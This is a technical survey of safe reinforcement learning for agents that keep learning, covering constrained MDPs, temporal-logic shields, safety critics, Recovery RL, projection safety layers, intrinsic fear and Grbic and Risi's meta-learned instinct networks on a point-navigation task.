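# Meta-learned instinct networks and other fixed safety components for policies that keep learning

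## Why safety is put in a separate part of the agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward over time.

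Some agents combine a task policy with a separate protective component. The task policy chooses actions to earn reward and keeps changing whenever the task changes. The protective component is trained beforehand and can veto, replace or modify the actions that the task policy proposes. Instincts, shields and safety filters are all protective components. Agents are split this way because of how policies learn, and because problems arise when one network has to learn both the task and the danger.

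### Exploration near a hazard

An agent learns an action's value only by trying it, so learning algorithms make it deviate at random from what currently looks best. When actions are continuous quantities, such as motor torques, the policy network outputs a mean action $a_\mu$ and the agent executes a sample from a normal distribution around that mean, $a \sim \mathcal{N}(a_\mu, \sigma)$. The deviation does little harm in open space, but near a hazard it can cause a violation even if the mean action is safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (Grbic and Risi, 2020), an agent navigates a plane with four forbidden zones, moving at most 0.1 units along each axis per step, with noise that starts at $\sigma = 0.05$. With those settings, an agent whose mean action would stop it 0.05 units short of a zone's edge lands inside the zone about one time in six. Staying farther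 from the edge would help, but an agent that has not yet found the edge has no reason to do so.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this the safe exploration problem. It is seldom a concern in a simulator, but they expect that simulators will not be good enough for very complex systems or for interaction with people, and that training will then move into the real world. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the release note for the benchmark that came with their paper, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random when training starts and could hit someone. An agent that has to learn new tasks throughout its working life is harder to fence off than a robot arm, and every new task brings a new period of random actions.

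### Reward, cost and budget

The standard way to state what "safe" means here is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward $r(s,a)$. The constrained version adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a cost budget $d$, the total cost that the agent may incur in an episode. The aim is a policy $\pi$ that solves

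$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

In the simplest case, the cost is 1 for every step on which the agent does something forbidden and 0 otherwise. The budget can be large. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark, counts a policy as safe when its cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25. Because the constraint applies to an average, single episodes can go far over the budget. In the experiments of *SHAPO* (2026), a modified training method for safe exploration, the unmodified algorithms reduced the average cost but did not reliably reduce the cost of the worst episodes.

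A designer who would rather keep a single number can subtract the cost from the reward, $r' = r - \beta c$, and train as usual, but $\beta$ is hard to choose. OpenAI describes a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough relative to the fine, reckless driving is the profitable policy, and training will tend to produce it. If the fine is too high, the agent may not learn to drive at all, because it can avoid collisions by staying still. Ray and colleagues add that nobody can compute the right $\beta$ from a safety requirement and check it before training.

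Theory does give a bound in some cases. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) models an unsafe state as a trap in which the agent receives $-C$ at every step forever. Let rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, let $\gamma < 1$ be the factor by which each further step of delay discounts a reward, and let $H^*$ be the longest time that can pass between the point of no return and the unsafe state itself. An optimal policy then always takes safe actions if

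$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max} .$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is about 0.1 when $H^*$ is 10 steps, 1.7 when it is 100, and 151 when it is 500. So the designer has to know how early a mistake becomes irreversible, which is usually unknown in an unfamiliar environment. *ROSARL* (2023) instead gives an algorithm that estimates, during training, the smallest penalty at which an optimal policy minimises the probability of reaching unsafe states. Both guarantees apply to an optimal policy, not to an agent that is still learning one. Without a model of its environment, such an agent learns about the penalty only by incurring it.

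Constrained algorithms let the weight vary instead. The most common ones replace $\beta$ with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this multiplier grows whenever the policy exceeds its budget, which increases the penalty on unsafe behaviour. In the car example, the designer fixes an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. This is an improvement because a designer can reason about a collision rate. But the multiplier rises only after the collision rate has risen. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to multipliers that oscillate and overshoot, and added terms from control engineering to damp them. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes multipliers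 that lag behind the policy when cost estimates arrive late, and according to *SHAPO* the balance between safety and reward still depends on settings such as the multiplier's initial value.

Meeting a constraint also reduces reward, sometimes by a lot. Ray and colleagues trained several algorithms on 18 simulated robot environments and scaled the results so that proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores constraints, scored 1 on both return and constraint violation. PPO with an adaptive multiplier cut the violation to 0.026, but its return fell to 0.24. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which recomputes its penalty at each update, scored 0.784 on return and 0.593 on violation. Some of the lost return is unavoidable, because an unconstrained robot can take a shorter path through the obstacles. These figures don't show how much is unavoidable, and the same uncertainty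 applies to any later claim that a safety method sacrifices little reward.

### What retraining does to learned avoidance

Even if the weighting succeeds and the policy learns to avoid hazards, that behavior is stored in the same network weights as the skill for the task, and training on a new task changes those weights. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of performance on earlier tasks after learning later ones. *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (Grbic and Risi, 2021) describes the risk that an agent forgets how to avoid hazards while it retrains.

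The evidence for this worry is mixed. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems*, trained two simulated running robots under a speed limit for eight million steps, removing or restoring legs every million steps. The agents trained with CPO forgot much of how to run in conditions they had already met, but their violations stayed minor. The researchers also tried PPO with elastic weight consolidation, a technique that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Those agents remembered how to run better but ignored the speed limit, which is unsurprising because their reward didn't include it. The researchers then subtracted the constraint cost from the reward, with $\beta = 5$. By its fourth period in the undamaged half-cheetah, one of the two robots, the resulting agent broke the limit less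 often than the CPO agent, possibly because it remembered the constraint from earlier periods.

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) found the same conflict between safety and memory in a larger study, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. They added a robot arm that must not tip over a coffee mug while it does other jobs, and found that existing methods generally fail to satisfy the constraints and prevent forgetting at the same time. However, a policy can violate its constraints after a change of task without having forgotten them. A robot that has just lost a leg moves differently, so even a policy with a perfect memory could break the speed limit in its first steps after the damage.

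Grbic and Risi's 2021 experiments point to another cause. They trained an ordinary policy on one task with hazards and then retrained it on others. The policy kept much of its avoidance behavior and collided less than a policy trained from scratch, but on one of the new tasks its collisions still rose in large spikes. Grbic and Risi attributed the spikes to random actions that nothing blocked. Forgetting, noise and changed dynamics are hard to tell apart in such collision curves.

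A component whose weights are frozen after training cannot forget what it learned, though it may fail in other ways. Because it sits between the task policy and the environment, it can correct both the deliberate and the random parts of an action. Another reason for separation is that learned constraints may transfer to new tasks better than learned rewards do, as Ray and colleagues conjecture. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, whereas a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. OpenAI listed safe transfer among the problems still open.

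### Learning across tasks

A frozen component has to learn what is dangerous before it is frozen. One way is meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it learns the next one quickly. It uses two nested loops. The inner loop learns one task, and the slower outer loop runs across tasks, adjusting the inner loop's starting point based on how well the inner loop did.

The best-known version is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. A network $f$ begins each task $\mathcal{T}_i$ with the same weights $\theta$, collects a small amount of data and takes a gradient step of size $\alpha$ to reduce its loss $\mathcal{L}$, which in reinforcement learning is the negative of the expected reward. The outer loop searches for the starting weights from which that step does most good:

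$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{\mathcal{T}_i \sim p(\mathcal{T})} \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}_i}\big(f_{\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}_i}(f_\theta)}\big).$$

The sum measures performance after the update. In the reinforcement-learning version, the agent gathers one batch of trajectories with $\theta$, updates, and gathers a second batch with the new weights. The outer loop scores only the second batch, so hazards the agent entered while gathering the first do not count toward the score. Finn and colleagues wanted fast adaptation, and their objective did not include safety during adaptation.

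Evolution can replace the outer gradient. Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, kept a population of networks, each with its own initial weights and learning settings. Each network learned its tasks by gradient descent and was scored on the result. The highest-scoring networks passed on their initial weights, with random mutations, but not the weights they had learned. The method is based on the Baldwin effect, the idea in biology that animals that learn a useful behaviour quickly leave more descendants, so selection gradually builds a readiness for that behaviour into the genes, although no animal inherits what its parents learned.

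The method needs no gradient through the inner loop, so the inner loop can be any length and the score can be any number. Fernando and colleagues got results comparable to MAML's on a curve-fitting problem. On a simulated cheetah that had to switch between running forwards and backwards, the method beat a variant in which offspring inherited the learned weights, because the variant's cheetahs only ran backwards. The variant did better on a task where the target speed rose in small steps. The researchers concluded that discarding the learned weights works better when tasks are varied or change quickly, though the direction-switching comparison rests on five evolutionary runs in total.

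The score used by an evolutionary outer loop can be chosen freely, which is useful for safety because it can include violations committed during exploration. The outer loop can also select weights that the inner loop never changes. Grbic and Risi obtained their instinct network this way in 2020.

They took the name from biology, where an instinct is an innate behaviour that evolution supplies and lifetime learning does not modify. Their clearest example is the rat, which avoids a compound in carnivore urine without having learned to. (They also cite a congenital fear of spiders and snakes in human infants, but the phrase in the study's title is "increased arousal", which is a weaker finding.) Fernando and colleagues quote the computer scientist Peter Turney on why instincts evolve: learning takes considerable resources, so a relatively stable environment favours behaviour that doesn't have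 to be learned. By that reasoning, behaviour should be instinctive where conditions stay the same from one lifetime to the next and learned otherwise.

### The fixed component and its main assumption

The two-part design fits in one line. In state $s$ the task policy proposes an action $a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|s)$, and the environment receives

$$a_{\text{exec}} = F(s, a; \varphi).$$

The protective component $F$ has fixed parameters $\varphi$, while the parameters $\theta$ of the task policy keep adapting. When $F$ returns the proposed action $a$ unchanged, it has let the proposal through. $F$ can be a shield that checks each proposal against a safety rule, or an instinct network that blends in its own action. If $F$ returned a safe action for every state and every proposal, the agent would be safe with any $\theta$, even with random weights at the start of a new task. A trained $F$ only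 approximates this, and only in states that resemble those it was trained on.

The design therefore assumes that hazards stay the same across tasks. In 2020 Grbic and Risi assumed a set of hazardous states $\mathcal{S}_h \subset \mathcal{S}$ that is the same for every task. In 2021 they made the stricter assumption that tasks differ only in their reward and that hazards look the same to the agent's sensors in every task. This is reasonable for a robot in a maze with crevasses, where only the goal moves. It is less reasonable for a household robot that must leave a hot pan alone when it cleans but pick it up when it cooks. Coursey and colleagues made the same assumption in 2025 but noted that for some systems the definition of safety may change with the task. Their 2026 problem definition gives each task its own costs and budgets.

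A fixed protective component can fail even if the hazards stay the same, because it has to detect when the agent is approaching one. Grbic and Risi define a hazard's neighbourhood as the states from which some available sequence of actions could lead into it. (Taken literally, this covers almost all of an open plane, so in practice the number of steps needs a limit.) The neighbourhood depends on how the agent moves. A wheeled robot needs more room to brake on a wet floor, so the neighbourhood of a wall grows even though the wall hasn't moved, and a component with fixed $\varphi$ may intervene too late.

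The value of this design depends on whether the safety component still protects the agent on tasks that were not in the component's training, and on how much reward the task policy loses with the component in place.

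## How a protective component judges and changes an action

At every step, a protective component estimates how dangerous the proposed action is and, if necessary, computes a different one. The estimate can come from a written rule or a trained network. A network can estimate the danger under one particular policy or under the best behaviour still possible, and this choice largely determines whether designers can reuse the component after the task changes.

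### Rules written in advance

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It adds operators for time, such as $G$ (always) and $X$ (at the next step), to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". For example, $G(r \lor Xg)$ holds if at every step either $r$ is true or $g$ is true one step later. Such formulas can also restrict patterns in the agent's actions, as in an example from *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that forbids choosing a given action in three consecutive states.

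Alshiekh and colleagues' running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the inlet valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow, which gives $G(\text{level} > 0) \land G(\text{level} < 100)$. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for three seconds. For closing, the formula is

$$G\big((\text{open} \land X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \land XXX\,\text{close})\big),$$

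so a valve that is open now and closed a second later must stay closed for two more seconds.

The shield has to act before the water level reaches a limit, because the valve can't be reversed immediately. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds. If it opens at 94 litres, with 2 litres arriving each second and none leaving, the tank reaches 100 litres. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing the valve at 3 litres could empty the tank before the valve may open again, so at low levels the shield keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres.

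An algorithm finds these limits by solving a game. The designer supplies an abstraction, a coarse finite-state model of how the environment can respond to each action. One player chooses the agent's actions, and the opponent chooses any response the abstraction allows. The algorithm computes the winning region $W$, the set of states from which the first player can avoid a violation forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield permits an action only if every response the abstraction allows leads to a state in $W$. For the water tank, the game has 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

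The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or replace a forbidden action with a permitted one afterwards. If the agent ranks several actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked one that it permits. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, that action creates a risk that no later behaviour could remove.

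In experiments on grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank, the shielded agents kept to the rules and did at least as well as the unshielded ones. The conditions were favourable, because the grid-world abstraction was exact and the Seaquest shield read depth, oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator, while the agent had only the screen image.

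The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. As soon as the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the game counts as won, and a shield built from the game then permits every action. For example, if a worn valve let in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could flood the tank.

### Risk under one particular policy

For a robot that works from camera images, nobody may be able to write down the constraints and the dynamics exactly. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, learn the risk from examples instead. Their safety critic is a neural network that approximates

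$$Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the state $s_t$ violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. A violation ends the episode, so the second term then disappears. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, the value is the probability that the agent will violate a constraint at some point if it takes action $a_t$ now and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards.

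A smaller $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ gives less weight to distant violations. At 0.9, a certain collision ten steps ahead counts as a risk of only 0.35. Raising $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ gives earlier warning. But when Thananjeyan and colleagues raised it too far, the estimated risk spread over so much of the state space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

The critic also needs examples of violations before the agent starts work. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent in various positions and steered it toward the nearest obstacle. These examples can come from earlier tasks in the same environment, since they only have to show ways of failing.

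The expectation in the formula is over the actions that $\pi$ will take later, so changing the policy can make the critic wrong. Suppose a move brings a robot to the edge of a pit. The robot's goal lies elsewhere, so its policy always turns back at the edge, and an accurate critic gives the move a risk of 0. The robot then retrains for a goal on the far side, and its new policy walks into the pit from that spot three times in ten. The move now has a risk of 0.3, even though the environment and the robot's dynamics are unchanged, but a frozen critic would still output 0. A frozen critic can also overestimate risk. If it was trained on a clumsy policy, it will block moves that a better policy could make safely.

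*MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a later method built on Recovery RL, deliberately uses that opposite error. Its critic starts out matched to the policy that collected its training data. Because the data consist largely of violations, the critic overestimates the risk at first and becomes less pessimistic as it adjusts to the new task policy. Both MESA and Recovery RL keep updating the critic while the task policy learns, which a frozen component cannot do.

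It is uncertain how much freezing a critic reduces performance. Thananjeyan and colleagues switched off the critic's updates in one simulated task, in which a robot arm has to pull out a block without toppling its neighbours. Performance fell much less than when they skipped the pretraining. This result supports using frozen critics, but the pretraining data came from attempts to reach the same block, so the experiment did not test the critic with a policy trained for a different goal.

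### The best case from here

The dependence on $\pi$ disappears if the formula assumes the safest possible next action in place of the one that the policy would choose:

$$Q^{*}_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c(s) + (1-c(s))\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot|s,a)}\Big[\min_{a'} Q^{*}_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\Big].$$

With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, the difference $1 - Q^{*}_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$ is a best-case safety value, the chance of staying safe if the agent takes action $a$ and from then on acts only to avoid violations. It depends on the transition probabilities $p$ and the hazards $c$, but not on the reward or the task policy. The correct value therefore stays the same if a new task changes only the reward, which makes it the natural quantity to learn once and reuse. In the pit example, the best-case risk is 0 both before and after retraining.

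The winning region of a temporal-logic shield is a yes-or-no version of the same idea. It also depends only on the safety rule and the model of the environment, and it contains only the states from which the agent can stay safe against every response in the model, however improbable.

Reuse is limited even in theory because the formula depends on the dynamics $p$. If the dynamics change, as when the wet floor lengthens a robot's braking distance, the old value is wrong.

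The best-case value also has a weakness that an accurate policy-specific critic avoids. It rates the edge of the pit as safe because the robot could turn back. A component that uses this value must therefore be ready to take over at the last safe moment and avoid the hazard competently. Risk can also accumulate. If the component allows every action with a best-case risk of at most 0.1, an agent can make ten moves in a row that each carry an independent 10 percent chance of disaster, for a total risk of about 65 percent. An accurate critic for the agent's actual policy would have included the later gambles in its estimate for the first move.

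Risk under any policy is at least as high as best-case risk, because no policy can do better than the best one. An accurate critic for an old policy gives the risk of taking the proposed action and then handing control to that policy. Its output therefore remains informative after the task changes, as long as the old policy is still available as a backup. So it makes more sense to freeze a critic together with the policy it describes than to freeze the critic alone.

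A best-case value learned from data tends to understate danger, because taking the minimum over noisy estimates favors those that are too low. Thananjeyan and colleagues already guard against underestimates in their policy-specific critic by training two copies and using the higher value.

### Blending two actions

After estimating the danger, the component needs a rule for changing the action. Suppose an agent moving in a two-dimensional plane is at 0.05 on the horizontal axis, and a hazard begins at 0.08. If the agent proposes the move $a_p = (0.08, 0.02)$, that move would take it to 0.13, past the start of the hazard.

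An instinct network mixes its own action $a_i$ into the proposal. In the 2020 design by Grbic and Risi, the executed action is

$$a_f = m \odot a_p + (1-m) \odot a_i ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors component by component. The modulation signal $m$ has one value between 0 and 1 for each direction of movement. Grbic and Risi call it the suppression signal, which is confusing because a high value means less suppression. With $m = (0.25, 1)$ and $a_i = (-0.1, 0)$, the horizontal part is $0.25 \times 0.08 + 0.75 \times (-0.1) = -0.055$, and the vertical part stays at 0.02. The agent executes $(-0.055, 0.02)$. It backs away from the hazard and keeps its harmless vertical movement.

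Blending limits the policy's influence without a hard switch. Moves in this environment lie between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, so with these settings the horizontal part of the executed move lies between $-0.1$ and $-0.05$ whatever the policy proposes. Blending also reduces the standard deviation of the exploration noise from 0.05 in the proposed move to 0.0125 in the executed move.

The rule needs a network that produces sensible values for both $m$ and $a_i$. In the 2020 design, the network receives the state of the environment but not the proposal, so it treats good and bad proposals alike. If the policy had already chosen to retreat with a horizontal move of $-0.08$, the same settings would change it to $-0.095$. An agent that has good reason to pass close to a hazard gets the same push.

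The formula also doesn't check whether the combined action is safe. Suppose a pillar stands straight ahead. The policy's action, $(0.08, 0.06)$, would pass it on one side, and the instinct network's action, $(0.08, -0.06)$, would pass it on the other. Both may be safe, but with $m = 0.5$ in both components, the agent executes $(0.08, 0)$ and heads for the pillar. The network can learn to avoid such mixtures only through training.

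### Switching to a recovery policy

Recovery RL executes one action or the other and never a mixture:

$$a_f = \begin{cases} a_p & \text{if } Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}(s,a_p) \le \varepsilon_{\text{risk}}, \\ a_{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_{\text{rec}}$ comes from a recovery policy, whose only objective is to reduce the critic's risk estimate, and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ is a threshold that the designer sets. If the critic gives the proposal $(0.08, 0.02)$ a risk of 0.4 and the threshold is 0.3, the recovery policy's action replaces the whole proposal, including the harmless vertical part. At an estimated risk of 0.29, the proposal would pass unchanged, so a small error in the critic's estimate can determine whether the proposal is replaced. If a policy can propose several candidate actions, a pre-trained critic can instead mask the risky ones, while softer filters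 only make them less likely.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL in six simulated environments and on a surgical robot that had to steer its arm around obstacles. They scored each method by the ratio of task successes to violations, with 1 added to both counts. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the robot, based on three runs per method. On the simulated block task, it performed consistently across a range of thresholds, while the results of rival methods depended more on the size of their penalty.

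Four of the five rival safety methods used the same pretrained critic but trained a single policy on reward and risk together, so the comparison with them is fairly direct evidence for separating the two aims. It is weaker evidence for a fixed component, because the critic and the recovery policy kept learning throughout. The ratio also doesn't show that Recovery RL succeeded less often than the best of its rivals in a version of the block task with a moving obstacle.

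The switch needs a recovery policy that can return the agent to safety. Thananjeyan and colleagues examined the remaining violations and found that in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when they occurred. The critic had predicted the danger, but the recovery policy failed to prevent it. The researchers consider this encouraging because the agent could call a human supervisor instead. That would help only if the warning came early enough for a person to respond, and the recovery policy may have failed because it took over too close to the hazard.

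Errors in the critic can also affect when the recovery policy takes over and what it does, because the policy learns from the same critic that triggers it. The researchers tried two versions of the recovery policy. One follows the critic's gradient directly, while the other uses a learned model of the environment to plan several steps ahead and choose the action sequence with the lowest estimated risk. The planning version did much better in the block tasks. The researchers suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic, but they did not test this separately.

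### Projecting onto the nearest permitted action

Projection keeps as much of the proposal as the constraint allows. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed it for systems such as data-centre cooling, in which a measured quantity like temperature must stay below a limit. Let $\bar c(s)$ be the current measurement and $C$ the limit. A small neural network $g(s)$ estimates how strongly each component of the action will raise the measurement, so that

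$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a .$$

The prediction is linear in the action, although $g$ can vary with the state in complicated ways. A safety layer placed after the policy then finds the closest action that respects the predicted limit:

$$a_f = \arg\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - a_p \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a \le C .$$

For a single constraint, the solution takes a few lines of arithmetic:

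$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\bar c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a_p - C}{g(s)^{\top} g(s)}\right), \qquad a_f = a_p - \lambda\, g(s).$$

The numerator is the amount by which the proposal would exceed the limit. If it is negative, $\lambda$ is 0 and the proposal passes unchanged.

In the example, $\bar c = 0.05$ is the agent's horizontal position, $C = 0.08$ is the limit, and $g = (1, 0)$ because only horizontal movement brings the agent closer to the hazard. The proposed action would take the agent to 0.13, which is 0.05 past the limit, so $\lambda = 0.05$ and the agent executes $(0.03, 0.02)$ instead. It still moves towards the hazard but stops exactly at the limit.

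Stopping exactly at the limit requires an accurate $g$. If the true effect of a horizontal move were twice the estimate, the corrected action would take the agent to 0.11. The formula also ignores how far the agent can move. An agent at 0.25 with the same proposal would need a horizontal move of $-0.17$ to return to 0.08, but it can move by only 0.1.

Several constraints can restrict an action at once, for instance in a corner between two walls. Dalal and colleagues compute $\lambda$ for each constraint and correct the action only for the constraint with the largest value, which can leave another constraint violated. They report no problems near corners in their tasks. For other systems, they suggest merging the constraints into one, such as the distance to the nearest wall, or solving the full optimisation problem at each step.

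They tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent set the velocity of a ball in a bounded space, and in the other two it steered a spaceship between walls by firing its engines. For each task, they trained $g$ on 1,000 episodes of random actions and then left it fixed while the policy learned. With the safety layer, the agent committed no violations in any of the ten runs per task. Penalising the agent for coming within a set distance of the walls did not prevent violations at any of the six distances they tried. The safety layer also sped up learning, and in the spaceship tasks only the agents that had it learned to reach the target. Part of this gain came from the set-up, because touching a wall ended the episode and cut off the search for a distant reward.

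The count of zero comes from evaluation episodes, one after each training episode. It excludes the random episodes used to train $g$, some of which ended at a boundary. Dalal and colleagues argue that in a real plant, a cautious backup controller would take over at such moments. Because $g$ does not use the reward, it should carry over to a new goal in the same space, but they pretrained it separately for each task and did not test this.

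Projection predicts the measurement one step ahead, and its formula predicts no change if the action is zero. But a spaceship with its engines off can still drift into a wall, so the researchers set the limit 0.05 short of the real boundary in a corridor 1 unit wide. Whether that gap is enough depends on speed. An object moving at speed $v$ that can brake at a rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop, so doubling its speed quadruples the distance. If a task policy learns to fly faster on a new task, a margin that was sufficient before could therefore become too small.

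The choice of training data mattered more than accuracy on that data. Training $g$ on episodes in which the agent repeated one random action throughout improved its predictions on held-out examples, but the safety layer then protected the agent less well. A low prediction error therefore doesn't prove that the component will work.

### Penalising fear instead of overriding actions

*Intrinsic fear* also trains a separate danger model, but leaves the agent's actions alone. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, combine it with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Their fear model $F$ estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. Training then moves $Q(s_t,a_t)$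 towards a reduced target, which the researchers write without a discount factor:

$$y_t = r_t + \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - \lambda_{\text{fear}}\, F(s_{t+1}).$$

In the running example, the agent would execute $(0.08, 0.02)$ unchanged and enter the hazard, and the penalty would make it less likely to choose that move next time. The agent also executes random exploratory actions unchanged. The method therefore needs no backup action, but it protects the agent only after learning has changed its policy.

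Intrinsic fear is meant to stop agents from forgetting dangers they have learned to avoid. Lipton and colleagues built a game in which an agent earns more reward the higher it climbs on a hill, but falls off if it goes too far. An ordinary agent learned to stay on the hill, then began to fall again as training continued. Agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. The fear model has its own store of dangerous states, so they remain in its training data even when the agent rarely meets them.

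Timing matters here, as it does in the water tank. During training, the fear model labels the last few states before each catastrophe as dangerous. With a window of five steps in a pole-balancing task, some runs ended in repeated failure because the model signalled danger too late to save the pole, so the researchers widened the window to 20 steps.

Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal policy enters the danger zone with probability at most $\epsilon$, a policy that is optimal under the penalty loses at most $\lambda_{\text{fear}}\,\epsilon$ in average reward. This bound does not limit the number of catastrophes. In Seaquest, where they counted every lost life as a catastrophe, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher than the ordinary agent but lost lives at a similar rate. The researchers suspect that it accepted deaths in exchange for points.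 The temporal-logic shield for the same game prevented the agent from breaking two rules about when to surface in exchange for points, but it did not protect against collisions with fish.

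## Evolving an instinct network together with the policy

An instinct network has to output a suitable modulation signal and a suitable action of its own in every state the agent can reach. Grbic and Risi's 2020 method, Meta-Learned Instinctual Networks (MLIN), evolves the instinct network together with the starting weights of the task policy and scores each pair on how well and how safely the policy then learns.

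*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Meta-Learning* (2019), a forerunner of the method, had no instinct network. It evolved the starting weights of a network that controls a simulated two-legged walker, and reinforcement learning kept changing those weights while the walker was in use. The walker's legs grew during its lifetime, so it had to keep adapting. Combining evolution with reinforcement learning generalised better than using either alone. MLIN adds the protective instinct network but was tested on a much simpler body, a point that moves in a plane.

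### Four goals and four forbidden zones

The agent is a point that starts at the centre of the plane, and its goal is at one of four positions, $(\pm 0.45, \pm 0.45)$. Four hazard zones make the routes to the goals longer. An episode ends when the agent comes within 0.01 units of the goal or after 20 steps. Both networks receive the agent's coordinates and the readings of eight range-finders, which measure how close the edge of a hazard zone is.

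Neither network receives the position of the goal. The agent can infer it only from the reward, which at each step is

$$r_t = -\lVert g - s_t \rVert - 10\,h(s_t),$$

where $g$ is the goal, $s_t$ is the agent's position, and $h$ is 1 inside a hazard zone and 0 elsewhere. Grbic and Risi hid the goal on purpose. If the agent could see it, a policy with fixed weights could head for any of the four goals, and there would be nothing to learn.

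An agent that never leaves the centre is 0.64 units from its goal on each of the 20 steps, which adds up to a score of $-12.7$. An agent that ran straight to the goal at full speed, with no zones in the way, would score between $-1$ and $-2$.

### What evolves and what learns

Each individual in the population is a set of numbers: the starting weights of the policy, the size $\sigma$ of its exploration noise, a learning rate and the weights of the instinct network. There are 480 individuals. For each one, the algorithm goes through the four goals and does the following:

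1. It gives the policy its inherited starting weights.
2. It lets the agent explore for 2,000 steps and puts it back at the centre whenever an episode ends. The policy proposes noisy actions, and the instinct blends its own action into them. The algorithm counts every step inside a hazard zone.
3. It updates the policy once with PPO, which learns from the actions the policy proposed, although the environment received the blended ones. The instinct does not change.
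4. It runs one more episode with the updated policy and no noise, and records the reward.
5. It discards the updated weights.

The individual's fitness adds up the results for the four goals:

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \big(R_i + V_i\big), \qquad V_i = -10\,n_i .$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward from the final episode, and $n_i$ is the number of exploratory steps that the agent spent in hazard zones. (The published pseudocode never resets $V$ between goals. Taken literally, a violation on the first goal would count four times, which is probably a slip.)

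The best 48 individuals become parents. The algorithm copies them to fill the next generation and adds random changes to the copies, with a standard deviation that starts at 0.01 and slowly shrinks. It carries the best individual over unchanged. It does not use crossover, so every child has one parent. Inheritance is Baldwinian, as in the method of Fernando and colleagues.

The penalty for violations during exploration, $V_i$, is very large compared with the rest of the score. An agent that stands still on all four goals scores about $-51$, and even a perfect navigator would score less than 50 points higher. Just five steps in a hazard zone, out of 8,000 exploratory steps, subtract 50 points, so an agent that finds every goal but takes those five steps scores lower than one that never moves.

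In the run that Grbic and Risi show in detail, early generations learned to avoid the zones but did not reach any goal. Only later generations learned to approach the goals.

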